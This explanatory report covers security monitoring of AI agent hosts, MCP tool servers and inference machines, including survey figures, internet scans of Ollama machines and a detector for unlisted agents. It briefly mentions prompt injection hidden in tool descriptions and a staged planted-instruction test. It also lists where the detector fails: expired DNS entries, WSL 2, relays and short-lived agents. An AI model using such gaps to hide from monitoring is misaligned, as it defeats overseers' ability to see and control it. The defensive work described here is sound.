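# Security monitoring of AI agent hosts, tool servers and inference machines on internal networks

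## What are agent hosts, tool servers and inference machines, and what does monitoring them mean?

Security monitoring means collecting records from an organisation's computers and networks, searching them for signs of intrusion, and acting on the findings. Security teams have long monitored office laptops, web servers and databases. Organisations now also have three kinds of internal machine that are together called AI hosts: agent hosts, which run AI agents; tool servers, which run the programs that give agents their tools; and inference machines, which serve language models.

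An agent host is a machine running software that lets a language model choose actions and carries them out with tools. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) count a program as an agent if it reaches a language model, either through a remote service or on the same machine, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools such as a command shell, the file system or a browser. Commercial coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex meet this definition, and so does a home-made script of a few dozen lines. The script is harder to monitor because it has no installer, product name or publisher's signature for a software inventory to identify it by.

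A tool server is a program that offers functions to an agent, such as reading files or querying a database. The AI host is the machine that program runs on. An inference machine is a computer, usually with graphics processors (GPUs), that runs a model and answers requests to it. Many organisations have none because their agents call a model in a provider's data centre. A laptop can fill all three roles if its owner runs a small model locally.

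A hypothetical software company has 300 developer laptops with agents on them, 20 machines that run shared tool servers, and 10 inference machines, for a total of 330 AI hosts. These numbers are invented and only illustrate the terms.

### One request, three machines

A developer at the invented company asks the coding agent on her laptop why last night's orders failed. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents generally work in the same broad way.

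The agent first assembles a prompt. In Codex this contains general instructions, a list of the tools that the model may ask for, a note of which folders the agent may write to, the current folder and the type of shell, and finally the developer's question. The agent sends the prompt to a model as an HTTP request. The model's address is a setting, and the invented company has pointed it at one of its own inference machines. Real organisations can do this too. Red Hat (2026) publishes instructions for redirecting Anthropic's Claude Code to a model on an organisation's own cluster, and the documentation of vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, covers the same arrangement. Both involve setting a few environment variables on the developer's machine.

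The inference machine breaks the text into tokens (numbered fragments), runs the model and streams back the output, which is either an answer for the developer or a request for a tool call. Here the model requests a database query. The agent passes the query to a tool server, which runs it on the orders database. The agent then adds the returned rows to the prompt and sends the expanded prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces an answer instead of another tool request, and a single question can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

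Bolin explains that Codex resends the conversation with every request instead of relying on the server to store it. Each request to the inference machine therefore contains the earlier messages, tool calls and results, including the rows from the orders database, at least until the conversation gets so long that the agent replaces the older part with a condensed version. Company data from across the network passes through the inference machine as text, even though the actions happen on the laptop and the tool server.

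### The Model Context Protocol and its two transports

Agents and tool servers need a common format for their messages. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. An MCP server can offer tools (functions the model may ask for), resources (data to read) and prompts (reusable templates). Agents and servers exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a text format for calling a function in another program. MCP's maintainers released its current version on 28 July 2026 and counted close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated builds download the same kit repeatedly, so that figure is a poor guide to how many tool servers companies run.

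The Model Context Protocol project's documentation uses "host" to mean the AI application that connects to tool servers, whereas a security team would use it to mean the machine that application runs on.

MCP has two standard transports, or ways of carrying messages. In one, called stdio, the agent starts the tool server as a subprocess on the same machine. According to the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the agent writes each message as a line of text to the server's standard input and reads the replies from its standard output, the channels command-line programs use to exchange text. This creates no network traffic, so the messages can't be inspected by a firewall or by a gateway, a proxy between agents and models or tool servers that can log and block requests. If the developer's agent used a stdio tool server for the orders query, the network would carry the connection from her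 laptop to the database but not the MCP message that triggered it.

All the evidence is then on the laptop. Canale and Soulis note that a running agent often appears as a tree of processes, with the agent at the top and its tool servers beneath it, started through general-purpose launchers such as npx, uvx or Python. The server may write log messages to a separate error channel, but the MCP specification allows the agent to capture, forward or ignore them. The server should exit once the agent closes its input, so someone who checks the laptop later may find no running server, only an entry in a configuration file. While it runs, a local tool server has the permissions of the user's account. Codex puts a sandbox around its own shell tool, but Bolin states explicitly that this sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers.

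The other transport, Streamable HTTP, suits the 20 shared machines at the invented company. The tool server runs as an independent process that can serve many agents at once, and each message to it is a separate web request. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires agents to copy the tool's name into the request headers, where a gateway can read it without opening the body. A log of those headers would show that the developer's agent called a tool named, for example, execute_sql, but it would show the query only if whoever wrote the tool had marked that parameter for copying too. In the specification's example of a SQL tool, the region goes into a header and the query stays in the body.

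The July 2026 revision also removed the session identifier that linked a series of requests. Developers wanted this change because it makes tool servers easier to run at scale, but an analyst reading the server's log must now find another way to tell which calls belong to the same conversation.

Even HTTP traffic may never cross the network. A developer can run an HTTP tool server on her own laptop, and the specification recommends that such a server listen only on the loopback address, whose traffic never leaves the machine. Traffic to a model running on the same laptop also stays there, so an agent with a local model and local tools can work without producing any packets that a network device could record.

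### What an intruder would want

Developer laptops hold source code and credentials for the code repository, cloud accounts, the model service and the systems behind the local tool servers. Canale and Soulis point out that MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, includes both discovering and modifying an agent's configuration. The agent itself is also useful to an intruder because it can already run commands under the developer's name.

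A shared tool server holds standing access to other systems. In *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) describe a product manager who connects one agent to a data warehouse, two project trackers, email and a customer support system, all for routine daily work. They add that MCP tools often have more authority than the task needs. An intruder may be able to use this access without breaking into the server, because the MCP specification recommends authenticating connections but doesn't require it. It says that servers "should" do so, and Errico and colleagues report that operators frequently neglect it. All three work for companies that sell security and compliance products, so they have an interest in the problem looking large, but readers can check the optional wording in the specification.

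An intruder on an inference machine may want the model weights, the GPU time or, for the reason given above, the prompts that pass through. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and they are worth stealing if the company trained or adapted the model itself but worth little if it downloaded a public one. GPU time is expensive whatever the model, and an intruder can use it or resell it. Large models often run across several machines. vLLM's *Security* page warns that all communication between these machines is insecure by default and that operators must put them on an isolated network, which means the main protection is already gone once an intruder reaches that network.

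### The records a security team can draw on

An endpoint sensor, often sold as endpoint detection and response (EDR), is software on a machine that records processes, files and connections and raises alerts. On the developer's laptop, it could record that the agent started a tool server and that the tool server connected to the database, but it would not record her question about the orders. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which describes the system Uber built to monitor its agents, starts from this limitation. A conventional sensor records that an agent wrote a file but not the prompt behind it, and an analyst may be unable to tell from the file alone whether it contains a saved setting or a stolen credential.

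An application log contains whatever a program's developers chose to record about its work. A web server typically writes a line for each request. A tool server might record the name of the tool, the caller and the time, or nothing at all.

Network flow records come from routers, firewalls and cloud networks. Like an itemised phone bill, they list the two addresses, the ports, the time and the amount of data, but not the content. For the orders question, they would show the laptop contacting the inference machine several times, and also a shared tool server if the agent used one.

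A session record is the stored sequence of an agent's prompts, model outputs, tool calls and results. Coding agents such as Cursor, Cline and Claude Code keep this data on the laptop in small databases and text files. Uber's system reads those files once an hour, joins the entries into whole sessions, adds the tool-server configurations and installed packages it finds, and forwards the result for analysis. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of a ticket in Jira, a task tracker, and the agent then reads SSH keys (files that give access to other machines) and makes a web request. Developers' programs do both all day. Here they are suspicious because the user asked only for a summary, and that request appears only in the session record.

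A gateway could capture some of the same material from the network, but Li and colleagues preferred to read the files on the laptop. They argue that gateways require changes to the agents, cannot handle streamed responses and miss the context on the machine. They are defending their own design, and their claim about streaming seems too strong, at least for tool calls, because the MCP specification provides a header for instructing proxies to pass a streamed reply straight through. They are right that gateways miss context, and a gateway also cannot monitor a tool server that runs over stdio.

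All of these records are most useful in one place. A security team collects and searches logs in a central system called a SIEM (security information and event management system), and usually writes its alert rules there too. Until a record reaches the SIEM, the only copy may be on a machine that an intruder controls.

### Four levels of monitoring

People who call a machine "monitored" can mean anything from a line in a spreadsheet to an analyst on call. Four levels keep these meanings apart, and each includes the ones before it:

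1. The machine is in the inventory, the organisation's list of its computers and who is responsible for them.
2. The machine carries an endpoint sensor.
3. Its application and session records reach the SIEM. For a machine that runs no agent, the application log is enough.
4. A tested detection exists for attacks on that kind of machine, and someone answers the alert.

Coverage is the share of AI hosts that reach a given level. It should be reported separately for each kind of host, because laptops outnumber everything else. If all 300 laptops at the invented company had a sensor and none of the other 30 machines did, coverage at level 2 would be 91%, even though no machine that serves a model would have a sensor.

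A laptop can reach level 2 without anyone in security knowing that it has an agent. The company lists every laptop it buys and installs a sensor before handing the laptop over, and a developer adds an agent months later. Level 3 is harder to reach by accident, because someone has to know that the agent exists and where it keeps its files before they can forward its session records.

Level 4 depends on people as much as on software. A SIEM can collect records that no rule examines, and a working rule can send alerts to a mailbox nobody reads. To test a detection, the team stages a harmless version of the attack, such as planting an instruction in a document to make a test agent open a decoy file. The detection passes if the alert appears and someone picks it up.

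## Which AI hosts do security teams monitor?

The 2026 surveys count organisations or agents, and the scans count programs or internet addresses. Neither counts AI hosts, so readers have to infer coverage at the four levels from answers to other questions. The closest answers come from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a not-for-profit security association. About half of the people it surveyed in autumn 2025 said their organisation kept some list of its agents, and 28% said their organisation could reliably trace agents' actions in all environments. In a separate survey, 16% of respondents were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents.

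### The surveys and their questions

Strata Identity paid for the Cloud Security Alliance's survey on lists and tracing, *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). Zenity paid for the Alliance's survey on detection, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), and Token Security paid for the one on unknown agents, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026).

Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) is a survey of chief information security officers (CISOs) and other security executives. Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, surveyed technology executives. Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, reports a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. For each survey, the table gives the figure most relevant to monitoring and the level it comes closest to.

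| Survey | Respondents and date | Funder | Answer | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, Strata survey | 285 IT and security professionals, September–October 2025 | Strata Identity | 21% keep a real-time registry of agents | 1 |
| Cloud Security Alliance, Strata survey | The same 285 | Strata Identity | 28% can reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system in all environments | 3 |
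| Cloud Security Alliance, Zenity survey | 445 IT and security professionals, September and November 2025 | Zenity | 16% are highly confident of detecting agent-specific threats | 4 |
| Cloud Security Alliance, Token survey | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | Token Security | 82% found a previously unknown agent in the past year | 1 |
| Okta | 306 security executives, June 2026 | Okta | 47% are confident they can identify all their agents | 1 |
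| Gravitee | 750 technology executives, December 2025 | Gravitee | About half of agents lack active monitoring | Unclear |
| Bromiley | 536 practitioners, plus 57 security leaders in a separate module, published July 2026 | Backslash Security | 63% of practitioners lack visibility into where AI models are used | 1 |

### Lists of agents

In the Strata survey, 21% of respondents had an agent registry that was updated in real time, and 32% had one that was not. Another 32% planned to build one within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Only 40% of the organisations had agents in production, so some of those without a registry may have had few agents to list.

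A machine may fall short of level 1 even when the registry is complete, because a registry lists agents and level 1 requires a list of machines. At the invented company from the previous section, a single entry for the approved coding assistant could cover all 300 laptops, so an analyst investigating one suspicious laptop couldn't tell from that entry whether the assistant was on it. Some registry entries are for agents that don't run on an internal machine. In the Token survey, 40% of respondents said unknown agents commonly emerged in web applications with built-in automation. Those agents generally run on the supplier's computers, where the customer can't install a sensor.

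The Token survey's best-known figure is that 82% of enterprises had discovered, in the past year, at least one AI agent or workflow that security or IT had not known about, as the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes it. The press release's headline says instead that 82% "have unknown AI agents in their environments", although an agent is no longer unknown once a team has found it. The figure also partly measures how hard teams looked, because a team that never searches will find nothing and be counted in the other 18%.

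In the same survey, 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into agents. If both percentages cover all the respondents, at least half reported high confidence and also found an agent they hadn't known about. The Cloud Security Alliance treats this as a contradiction, and for many of these organisations it probably is, especially the 41% that found unknown agents more than once. But the two answers can be consistent, because a team with good search tools has better grounds for confidence and is also more likely to find a forgotten script.

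Okta asked executives a stricter question, whether they could identify *all* the agents in their environment. The 47% who were confident include people who merely agreed with the statement; fewer than 30% strongly agreed. Executives may also give more optimistic answers than practitioners. Bromiley compares the two groups' answers to an identically worded question about whether their organisation has a formal programme for managing AI risk, and 50% of leaders said yes, against 36% of practitioners. Only 57 leaders took part, so their figure could be off by about 13 percentage points through chance, but the direction of the gap suggests that Okta's 47% may be too high.

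In the SANS survey, the share of practitioners who said they lacked visibility into their organisation's use of AI models, and into what those models could expose, rose from 56% in 2025 to 63% in 2026. This visibility requires more than an inventory of machines, since a team could list every inference machine and still not know which customer records pass through them.

The security chief at the invented company could therefore give truthful answers to these surveys that seem inconsistent. She might report high visibility because every laptop has a sensor, but also report a previously unknown agent because someone found a script on a build server. She might also have no real-time registry and not know what data the models receive. Averaging percentages from different surveys is misleading because the surveys cover different questions.

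### Sensors, records and detections

No figure in the table gives the share of AI hosts that carry an endpoint sensor, which level 2 requires. Gravitee's figure comes closest, but sources report it differently. The Gravitee press release says 47% of agents are "not actively monitored and not secured", while CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) puts the share from the same survey at 53%. The two numbers add up to 100%, so someone may have swapped the monitored and unmonitored shares.

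Gravitee's figures fit an ungoverned share of 53% slightly better than one of 47%. According to CSO Online, Gravitee estimated a total of about 3.1 million agents by multiplying an average of 36.9 per company by about 85,000 large companies in the UK and the US. The press release says more than 1.5 million of these agents are ungoverned. A 53% share would be 1.67 million, while 47% would be 1.48 million, just short of that.

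Either version supports "about half", but it's less clear what it is half of. CSO Online calls its figure a mean percentage. If Gravitee averaged the estimates of 750 executives, a company with five agents counts as much as one with five hundred. The category also combines monitoring with security, so it's unclear where an agent belongs if its logs reach the security team but its permissions are far too wide. Executives also can't include agents they don't know about. David Shipley, who heads a security training firm, told CSO Online that the real share of unmonitored agents must be higher than 53%, but he gave no count of his own.

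The Strata survey's figure on tracing is relevant to level 3, because nobody can trace an agent's actions without records of them. Tracing is a stricter test than level 3 in one respect, since a company might collect every log and still be unable to tell whose agent acted because several agents share an account. In Okta's survey, 21% of organisations used shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions to govern agents' access. Strata's question also specified tracing "in all environments", so a company that traces everything on its laptops and nothing on its servers would have to answer no. However, nobody checked the answers of the 28% who said yes.

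The evidence for level 4 is weaker still. In the Zenity survey, 16% had high confidence in detecting agent-specific threats and 44% had low or no confidence. Level 4 requires a tested detection, and a confident respondent may never have run a test. In the SANS survey, Bromiley puts monitoring for breaches as part of AI governance at 16%, behind security assessments (30%), work with IT and data teams on secure deployment (26%) and writing risk frameworks (19%). These shares add up to 91%, which suggests that each respondent picked one main activity. If so, the 16% leaves out teams that monitor for breaches but spend more time on assessments.

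Someone also has to act on an alert. In Okta's survey, 26% of organisations could revoke an agent's access within minutes, while 5% could not identify or stop a rogue agent. The Cloud Security Alliance reports from the Zenity survey that detecting and responding to agent incidents takes hours or even days. Agents act so quickly that a response that takes hours will usually come too late to prevent damage.

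### What the funders' interests change

Most of these funders sell products that address the problem they describe. Token Security sells discovery and control of agents, Strata sells identity management, Zenity sells agent security, and Okta recommends its own product for agents at the end of its report. Token, Strata and Zenity also helped write the questions for the surveys they paid for, although the Cloud Security Alliance's analysts handled the data.

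This gives much more reason to distrust the headlines than to think that anyone made up the responses. A funder can choose questions that most organisations will have embarrassing answers to, then describe those answers in the most alarming way, as happened with the 82%. Some of the results also don't support the sales pitch. A company that sells visibility into agents gains little from a finding that 68% of organisations believe they already have it, and Strata's survey found that more than half of organisations had at least some registry.

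The ranking of the figures is more believable than their exact values. More organisations claim to have a list than to trace actions, and more claim to trace actions than to have high confidence in detection. Each task is harder than the one before and partly depends on it, so one would expect a decline even if all the percentages are off by several points.

### Counts taken from developers' machines

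In *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026), Snyk, which sells security tools for software developers, analysed anonymised data from scans of developers' machines. It found that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP tool server installed, 43% ran two or more AI coding tools, and 37% ran three or more. Among developers with MCP servers, the top 1% ran 13 or more at the same time.

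At the same rate, about 150 of the invented company's 300 laptops would run tool servers, compared with 20 shared machines. A security team that protected only the shared machines, which are the easiest to list, would miss most of the machines running tool servers.

The rate at an ordinary company may be lower, because Snyk's data include early adopters of its product for securing agents, who probably use agents more than most people. The scan also recorded only what was installed, not whether a security team was monitoring it. Snyk writes that developers often install these servers outside central review, which is plausible, but it gives no percentage.

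Snyk's own scanner reported at least one security finding for one in seven developers with MCP servers, and a high or critical one for one in twelve. These findings don't mean that anyone had broken in, but they are a reason to care about the missing inventory. Snyk also confirmed 392 cases of prompt injection in tool descriptions, the text that describes a tool to a model. An endpoint sensor would not normally inspect that text.

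A second Snyk figure has been repeated more than it deserves. Snyk's *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026) draws on more than 3,000 enterprise accounts and claims that most security programmes see only about a third of their organisation's AI. Canale and Soulis repeat the claim. Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) explains how Snyk got the figure. Snyk counted the AI models in each account, then added the agents, tool servers, software packages, datasets and other components around them. The full count was about three times the count of models alone.

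"A third" is the ratio of models to all AI components. It would equal the share that security teams see only if every team listed all of its models and nothing else. The components also include datasets and software packages, which aren't machines, so the figure can't measure what share of AI hosts are monitored. For an inventory, it shows only that a list of approved models will leave out most of the software that acts on a model's output.

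### Scans of the internet

Researchers have also counted inference machines from outside, mostly by looking for Ollama, a popular free program for running language models on one's own hardware. Search engines such as Shodan and Censys continually probe internet addresses and index the services that respond. Of three counts of exposed Ollama machines, the largest is more than 150 times the smallest.

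The newsletter post *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* compares two Shodan counts of machines running Ollama. Cisco's security researchers found 1,139 in September 2025, and the post's author ran the same query in April 2026 and found over 25,000. The author concedes that Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama, but doubts that this alone explains a 22-fold rise. That is reasonable, but nobody can say how much of the increase is growth without measuring how much Shodan improved.

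SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, counted 175,108 machines that answered at least once over 293 days. Of these, 36% appeared only once. The 13% that appeared more than a hundred times, about 23,000 machines, produced nearly 76% of all sightings. That group is close in size to Shodan's April figure. The dates and methods differ, so the match could be partly coincidence, but it suggests that the larger total mainly reflects machines that came and went.

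These scans are a poor guide to internal networks because a scanner on the internet can count only the machines that respond to it. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. If an employee changes that default on a computer behind the company firewall, colleagues and any intruder on the same network can reach the model, but Shodan still can't. All three counts would therefore miss the ten inference machines at the invented company.

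The machines that do answer are often not corporate servers. SentinelLABS places 56% of them on fixed-line telecoms networks, which include home broadband, and could not classify the network type of 19%. Under a different grouping, large cloud providers and telecoms or residential networks each account for 32%. Even an address at a cloud company doesn't show what kind of tenant is using it. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* points out that an outsider can't tell a student's side project from a machine that processes customer data for a regulated business.

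A scan also can't show whether a machine has a sensor or whether anyone reads its logs. Scans have found that thousands of people changed Ollama's setting so that strangers could connect without a password. Many of these machines were in use. In a sample of 254 in the EU, between 8% and 12% had a model loaded whenever they were checked, day or night. People who do this on the open internet are unlikely to be more careful on an office network they think of as private.

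### Laptops, servers and GPU nodes

Laptops are probably the best covered at level 2, because companies usually install the sensor before anyone installs an agent. The agent itself is easier to miss, and other controls do little to help find it. Canale and Soulis note that network equipment can't identify the process behind a connection and can't monitor laptops that leave the corporate network. Their Windows detector missed agents inside WSL 2, a Linux system that developers run within Windows, so software that monitors a laptop can still miss part of it.

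There is less evidence on servers. In the Token survey, respondents most often named internal automation or scripting environments (51%) as a place where unknown agents emerged. Much of that automation presumably runs on servers, but the survey did not separate servers from laptops. Like a laptop, a server can reach level 2 if it already had a sensor when someone added the agent.

For GPU nodes, neither the surveys nor the scans give a figure at any of the four levels. One reason to expect fewer sensors on them is that research or machine-learning teams often build and maintain them, outside the IT department's process for setting up standard servers. Surveys support this explanation only indirectly, because their questions covered AI in general rather than GPU nodes. Okta found that 33% of security executives named silos between AI and security teams as a barrier to securing AI, and that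 20% of organisations left the management of agents to whichever team had deployed them. In the Zenity survey, only 15% said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

Kernel support is a more technical obstacle. A Linux sensor needs access to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to record new processes and connections. Some sensors load their own module into the kernel and others use eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside it, but both kinds support only particular kernel versions. GPU drivers also have to match the kernel, so teams tend to stop updating both once they work together. If the sensor doesn't support that kernel version, the team has to either accept a sensor that works badly or not at all, or upgrade the kernel and risk stopping the GPUs.

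Teams also worry that a security sensor will slow their machines down. When one model runs across several machines, they exchange data constantly and wait for the slowest, so a short delay on one leaves expensive hardware idle on the others. This worry may be exaggerated for inference, since the sensor runs on the CPU and most of the model's arithmetic happens on the GPUs. A team can check by comparing its own nodes' tokens per second with the sensor on and off.

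Canale and Soulis ran their detector once an hour, and each scan took about 154 milliseconds, or roughly 0.004% of the time, which no one would notice. But they measured this on a single Windows workstation, and their program takes hourly snapshots, whereas an endpoint sensor records events continuously. The result is reassuring for laptops but is of almost no use for estimating the overhead on a busy GPU node.

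Containers package a program with everything it needs and may exist for only a few seconds, so an hourly inventory can miss one that starts and finishes between scans. Canale and Soulis saw this effect on their workstation, where a scan caught an intermittent agent only about one time in three. A sensor that runs continuously on the underlying machine avoids the problem, because containers share that machine's kernel and the sensor can record the processes inside them. If a cloud provider controls the machine, however, the customer usually has to build a sensor into the container or rely on whatever logs the provider supplies. Some coding agents already run in the cloud. GitHub's cloud agent, for example, edits files and runs tests there and, as Canale and Soulis note, leaves no footprint on the developer's laptop.

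## How can unlisted AI hosts be found?

A security team can find most commercial agents by searching each machine for known program names, installation records and configuration files. A home-made agent has none of these, so the team has to detect it while it is running and recognise that it is connected to a language model. Shared tool servers and inference machines answer requests over the network, so the team can find them by scanning it.

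Canale and Soulis ran the main test of searching individual machines. Their open-source program, Agent Detector, reads what Windows already stores about processes, connections and files. It doesn't read prompts or documents, and it sends nothing over the network while it searches.

### Traces on a Windows machine

Canale and Soulis sort the evidence into six layers:

- Identity: the program's file name, install path and publisher's signature.
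- Runtime: its command line, the code libraries it has loaded, and the processes above and below it.
- Network: its connections, the services at the other end, and any ports on which it accepts requests.
- Installation: records of installed programs, editor extensions and software packages.
- Configuration: settings folders, lists of MCP servers, and variables that hold a model's address.
- History: Windows' own records of which programs have run, and the dates on an agent's history folders.

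Runtime and network evidence mostly disappears when the program stops, but the other layers can reveal an agent that nobody is using during the search.

They also divide AI software into nine classes. The table gives the layers that usually provide the strongest evidence for each.

| Class | Examples | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code, Codex CLI | Identity, runtime, network, configuration, history |
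| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop, ChatGPT desktop app | Identity, network, installation, configuration, history |
| Code editors built around AI | Cursor, Windsurf | Identity, network, installation, configuration, history |
| Agents added to other code editors | GitHub Copilot, Cline | Network, installation, configuration |
| Programs that run models locally | Ollama, LM Studio | All six |
| AI browsers and browser extensions | Perplexity Comet | Identity, installation, history |
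| Frameworks for building agents | CrewAI, AutoGen | Network, installation |
| Home-made agents | A script that calls a model in a loop and runs commands | Runtime, network |
| Supporting infrastructure | MCP servers, relays, automated browsers | Runtime, configuration |

The table includes tool servers and local models as well as agents, because a team that wants a full list of AI hosts needs to look for all three.

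Canale and Soulis compared Claude Code with a short Python agent on the same workstation. Claude Code left evidence in all six layers, including two versions of an editor extension and a folder of project history. The Python agent left two traces: a connection to Anthropic's API and a command shell it started. It ran as python.exe, like every other Python script on the machine. Configuration can sometimes help identify a home-made agent, for example if its author stored the model's address in an environment variable, but this agent had no such configuration.

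Searching by product name works well for products but badly for scripts. Microsoft offers such a search as a preview feature in Defender for Endpoint, its endpoint sensor. It finds named agents, such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw, and the MCP servers in their configurations. Microsoft says the search supports more than 20 agents across Windows and macOS. Canale and Soulis know of no way for it to find agents that aren't products.

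Product lists also go out of date. Agent Detector's catalogue lists 39 tools and has 184 entries for model services and related addresses. An earlier version reported GitHub's command-line agent on a machine that didn't have it, because a different GitHub product had started using the same settings folder.

### The behavioural-twin argument

Endpoint sensors often catch unknown malware by its behaviour, but home-made agents are harder to identify this way because ordinary developer tools behave similarly. An agent keeps an encrypted connection to a remote service and runs commands. The command npm install, which developers use every day, also downloads files over an encrypted connection and runs commands.

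To turn this into a general argument, Canale and Soulis describe what an observer can see of a running program *p* as a pair, (β(*p*), ι(*p*)). Here β(*p*) is the program's behaviour, such as its tree of processes and the number, timing and size of its connections, and ι(*p*) is its identity, meaning the names of the software and of the remote service. Two programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins if β(*a*) = β(*b*) but ι(*a*) ≠ ι(*b*).

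A detector that uses only behaviour is a function *f* of β. Both twins have the same β, so the detector must give the same answer for both. If *a* is an agent and *b* is not, it either misses *a* or raises a false alarm about *b*.

The paper calls this trivial, and logically it is, but it matters because twins are easy to make. For example, suppose a script polls a model's API and passes commands to a shell. Replacing the model's address with that of a public index of Python packages produces an ordinary automation script with the same process tree and the same connections.

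Agent Detector therefore starts by identifying the remote service. Windows can list the process that owns each connection and the remote IP address, but not the service's name. The detector finds the name in the DNS cache, where Windows briefly stores the names it has looked up and their addresses, or infers it from address ranges that a provider has reserved for its API. It then checks whether the process has a shell or an interpreter among its children or grandchildren, which would suggest an agent, because a connection to a model alone could belong to a simple chat program.

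The argument applies only to exact twins, and real agents may differ from real automation in ways that a better behavioural detector could use. For instance, a model's answer arrives as a stream of small pieces, and an agent often runs its next command when the stream ends. The paper's definition of behaviour includes timing and volume, so the argument doesn't rule out a detector that uses them.

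There is some evidence that these patterns can reveal agents and their tasks. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) identify individual agents from encrypted traffic. Canale and Soulis cite an F1 score of 0.866 for this work, where 1 would mean no missed agents and no false identifications. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) infer the task of a group of cooperating agents and test this with only part of the traffic visible.

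However, these results are a poor guide to how many false alarms a company would get, because telling one agent from another is a different problem from telling an agent from a build script. The twin argument is a strong objection to simple rules about shells and connections. It is still unknown whether a richer behavioural detector would work on real laptops, and Canale and Soulis leave that question to future work.

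### The test on one workstation

Canale and Soulis wrote 12 synthetic agents in Python, Node.js and PowerShell. Every five seconds, most of them called a real model service with an invalid key, so they never received a model's output, and sent a harmless command to a shell. They also added three AI components that weren't agents: a process that loaded a library for running models, an MCP server on its own, and a script that called a model but had no tools.

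They also ran nine benign workloads. Three behaved like the agents, five were developer tasks such as npm install and copying a code repository, and one was a script that had inherited a model-address setting but didn't use it. They repeated everything five times with standard user rights and counted a program as detected if the detector flagged it in most runs.

Two behavioural rules were tested for comparison. The narrow rule flags an interpreter, such as Python, that has an encrypted web connection and a shell beneath it in the process tree. The broad rule flags any program with both.

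| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | AI components found, of 3 | Benign workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Narrow behavioural rule | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Broad behavioural rule | 10 | 1 | 4 |

Both rules flagged all three twins and npm install. On the workstation itself, the broad rule also flagged the VS Code editor and Windows Explorer. Both rules missed the agent that used a local model, because it had no outside connection, and the agent that controlled a browser instead of a shell.

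The perfect score makes Agent Detector look better than it is. It detected two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs, and when the authors repeated the test with administrator rights, it found 11 of the 12. They had also corrected the program after earlier versions failed this same test. One version flagged the script with the inherited setting, and the next missed all four agents whose providers share their addresses with other websites. Those five cases show that the corrections worked, but not how the program would perform on new cases.

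Every scan also took place within seconds of an agent starting, when the evidence was fresh. Even without these problems, 12 agents are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the share of agents found runs from 74% to 100% and overlaps with the intervals for the two rules.

The result on the twins is more useful than the totals. Agent Detector distinguished all three twins from the agents they copied, while neither rule distinguished any. The twins were built for the test, so the rules' false-alarm rate depends on how many were included, but the rules also raised false alarms on npm install and VS Code, which are real programs.

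The scans can run more than once an hour because each used only about 0.4 seconds of processor time across several cores. A scan every ten minutes would use about a minute of processor time a day.

### What the scan misses

The DNS cache was the weakest part of the method. Many providers use content-delivery networks whose addresses also serve unrelated websites, so the detector needs the cached name to recognise a connection to a provider. OpenAI's entries last at most one minute, and entries for the three other providers tested last at most five minutes.

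Canale and Soulis kept 12 agents connected to these providers for six minutes and scanned every 15 seconds. After 295 seconds, the detector could no longer attribute any of the connections, although all 12 were still open. An hourly scan will therefore usually miss an agent that opens one connection and keeps it open. Anthropic's reserved address ranges don't have this problem because they don't expire.

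Besides the agent inside WSL 2, the detector missed one that ran for only five seconds and one that reached its model through a relay, an intermediate server whose address wasn't in the catalogue. Each gap needs a different control:

| What the scan misses | Complementary control |
|---|---|
| A connection whose DNS entry has expired | A continuous log of DNS lookups and the processes that made them |
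| An agent that runs briefly or intermittently | A continuous log of process starts and connections |
| An agent inside WSL 2, a container or a virtual machine | A sensor inside that system, or network records for the whole laptop |
| An agent that uses an unlisted relay | An outgoing proxy that allows only approved destinations |
| An agent that runs in a provider's cloud | The cloud platform's own inventory |
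| A laptop on which the scanner has stopped | An alert when the laptop's regular scan summary doesn't arrive |

Sysmon, a logging tool for Windows, can provide both continuous logs. Canale and Soulis suggest, but didn't test, a rule that flags any process that looks up a model provider's name and then starts a shell. The rule would apply the same principle as Agent Detector without depending on a cache, and it would catch an agent that ran for five seconds. It would not find an agent that someone has installed but not yet used, so the periodic scan would still be worth running.

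### How much repeated scans help

Canale and Soulis scanned an intermittent agent 40 times at random intervals and found it 15 times. The agent called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call.

If each scan has a one-third chance of finding an unlisted agent, and the result of one scan doesn't change the chances of the next, then the chance that *n* scans all miss the agent is (2/3)ⁿ. Three scans have a 1 − (2/3)³ chance of finding it, or about 70%. Eight scans, which take a working day at one scan an hour, have a 1 − (2/3)⁸ chance, or about 96%.

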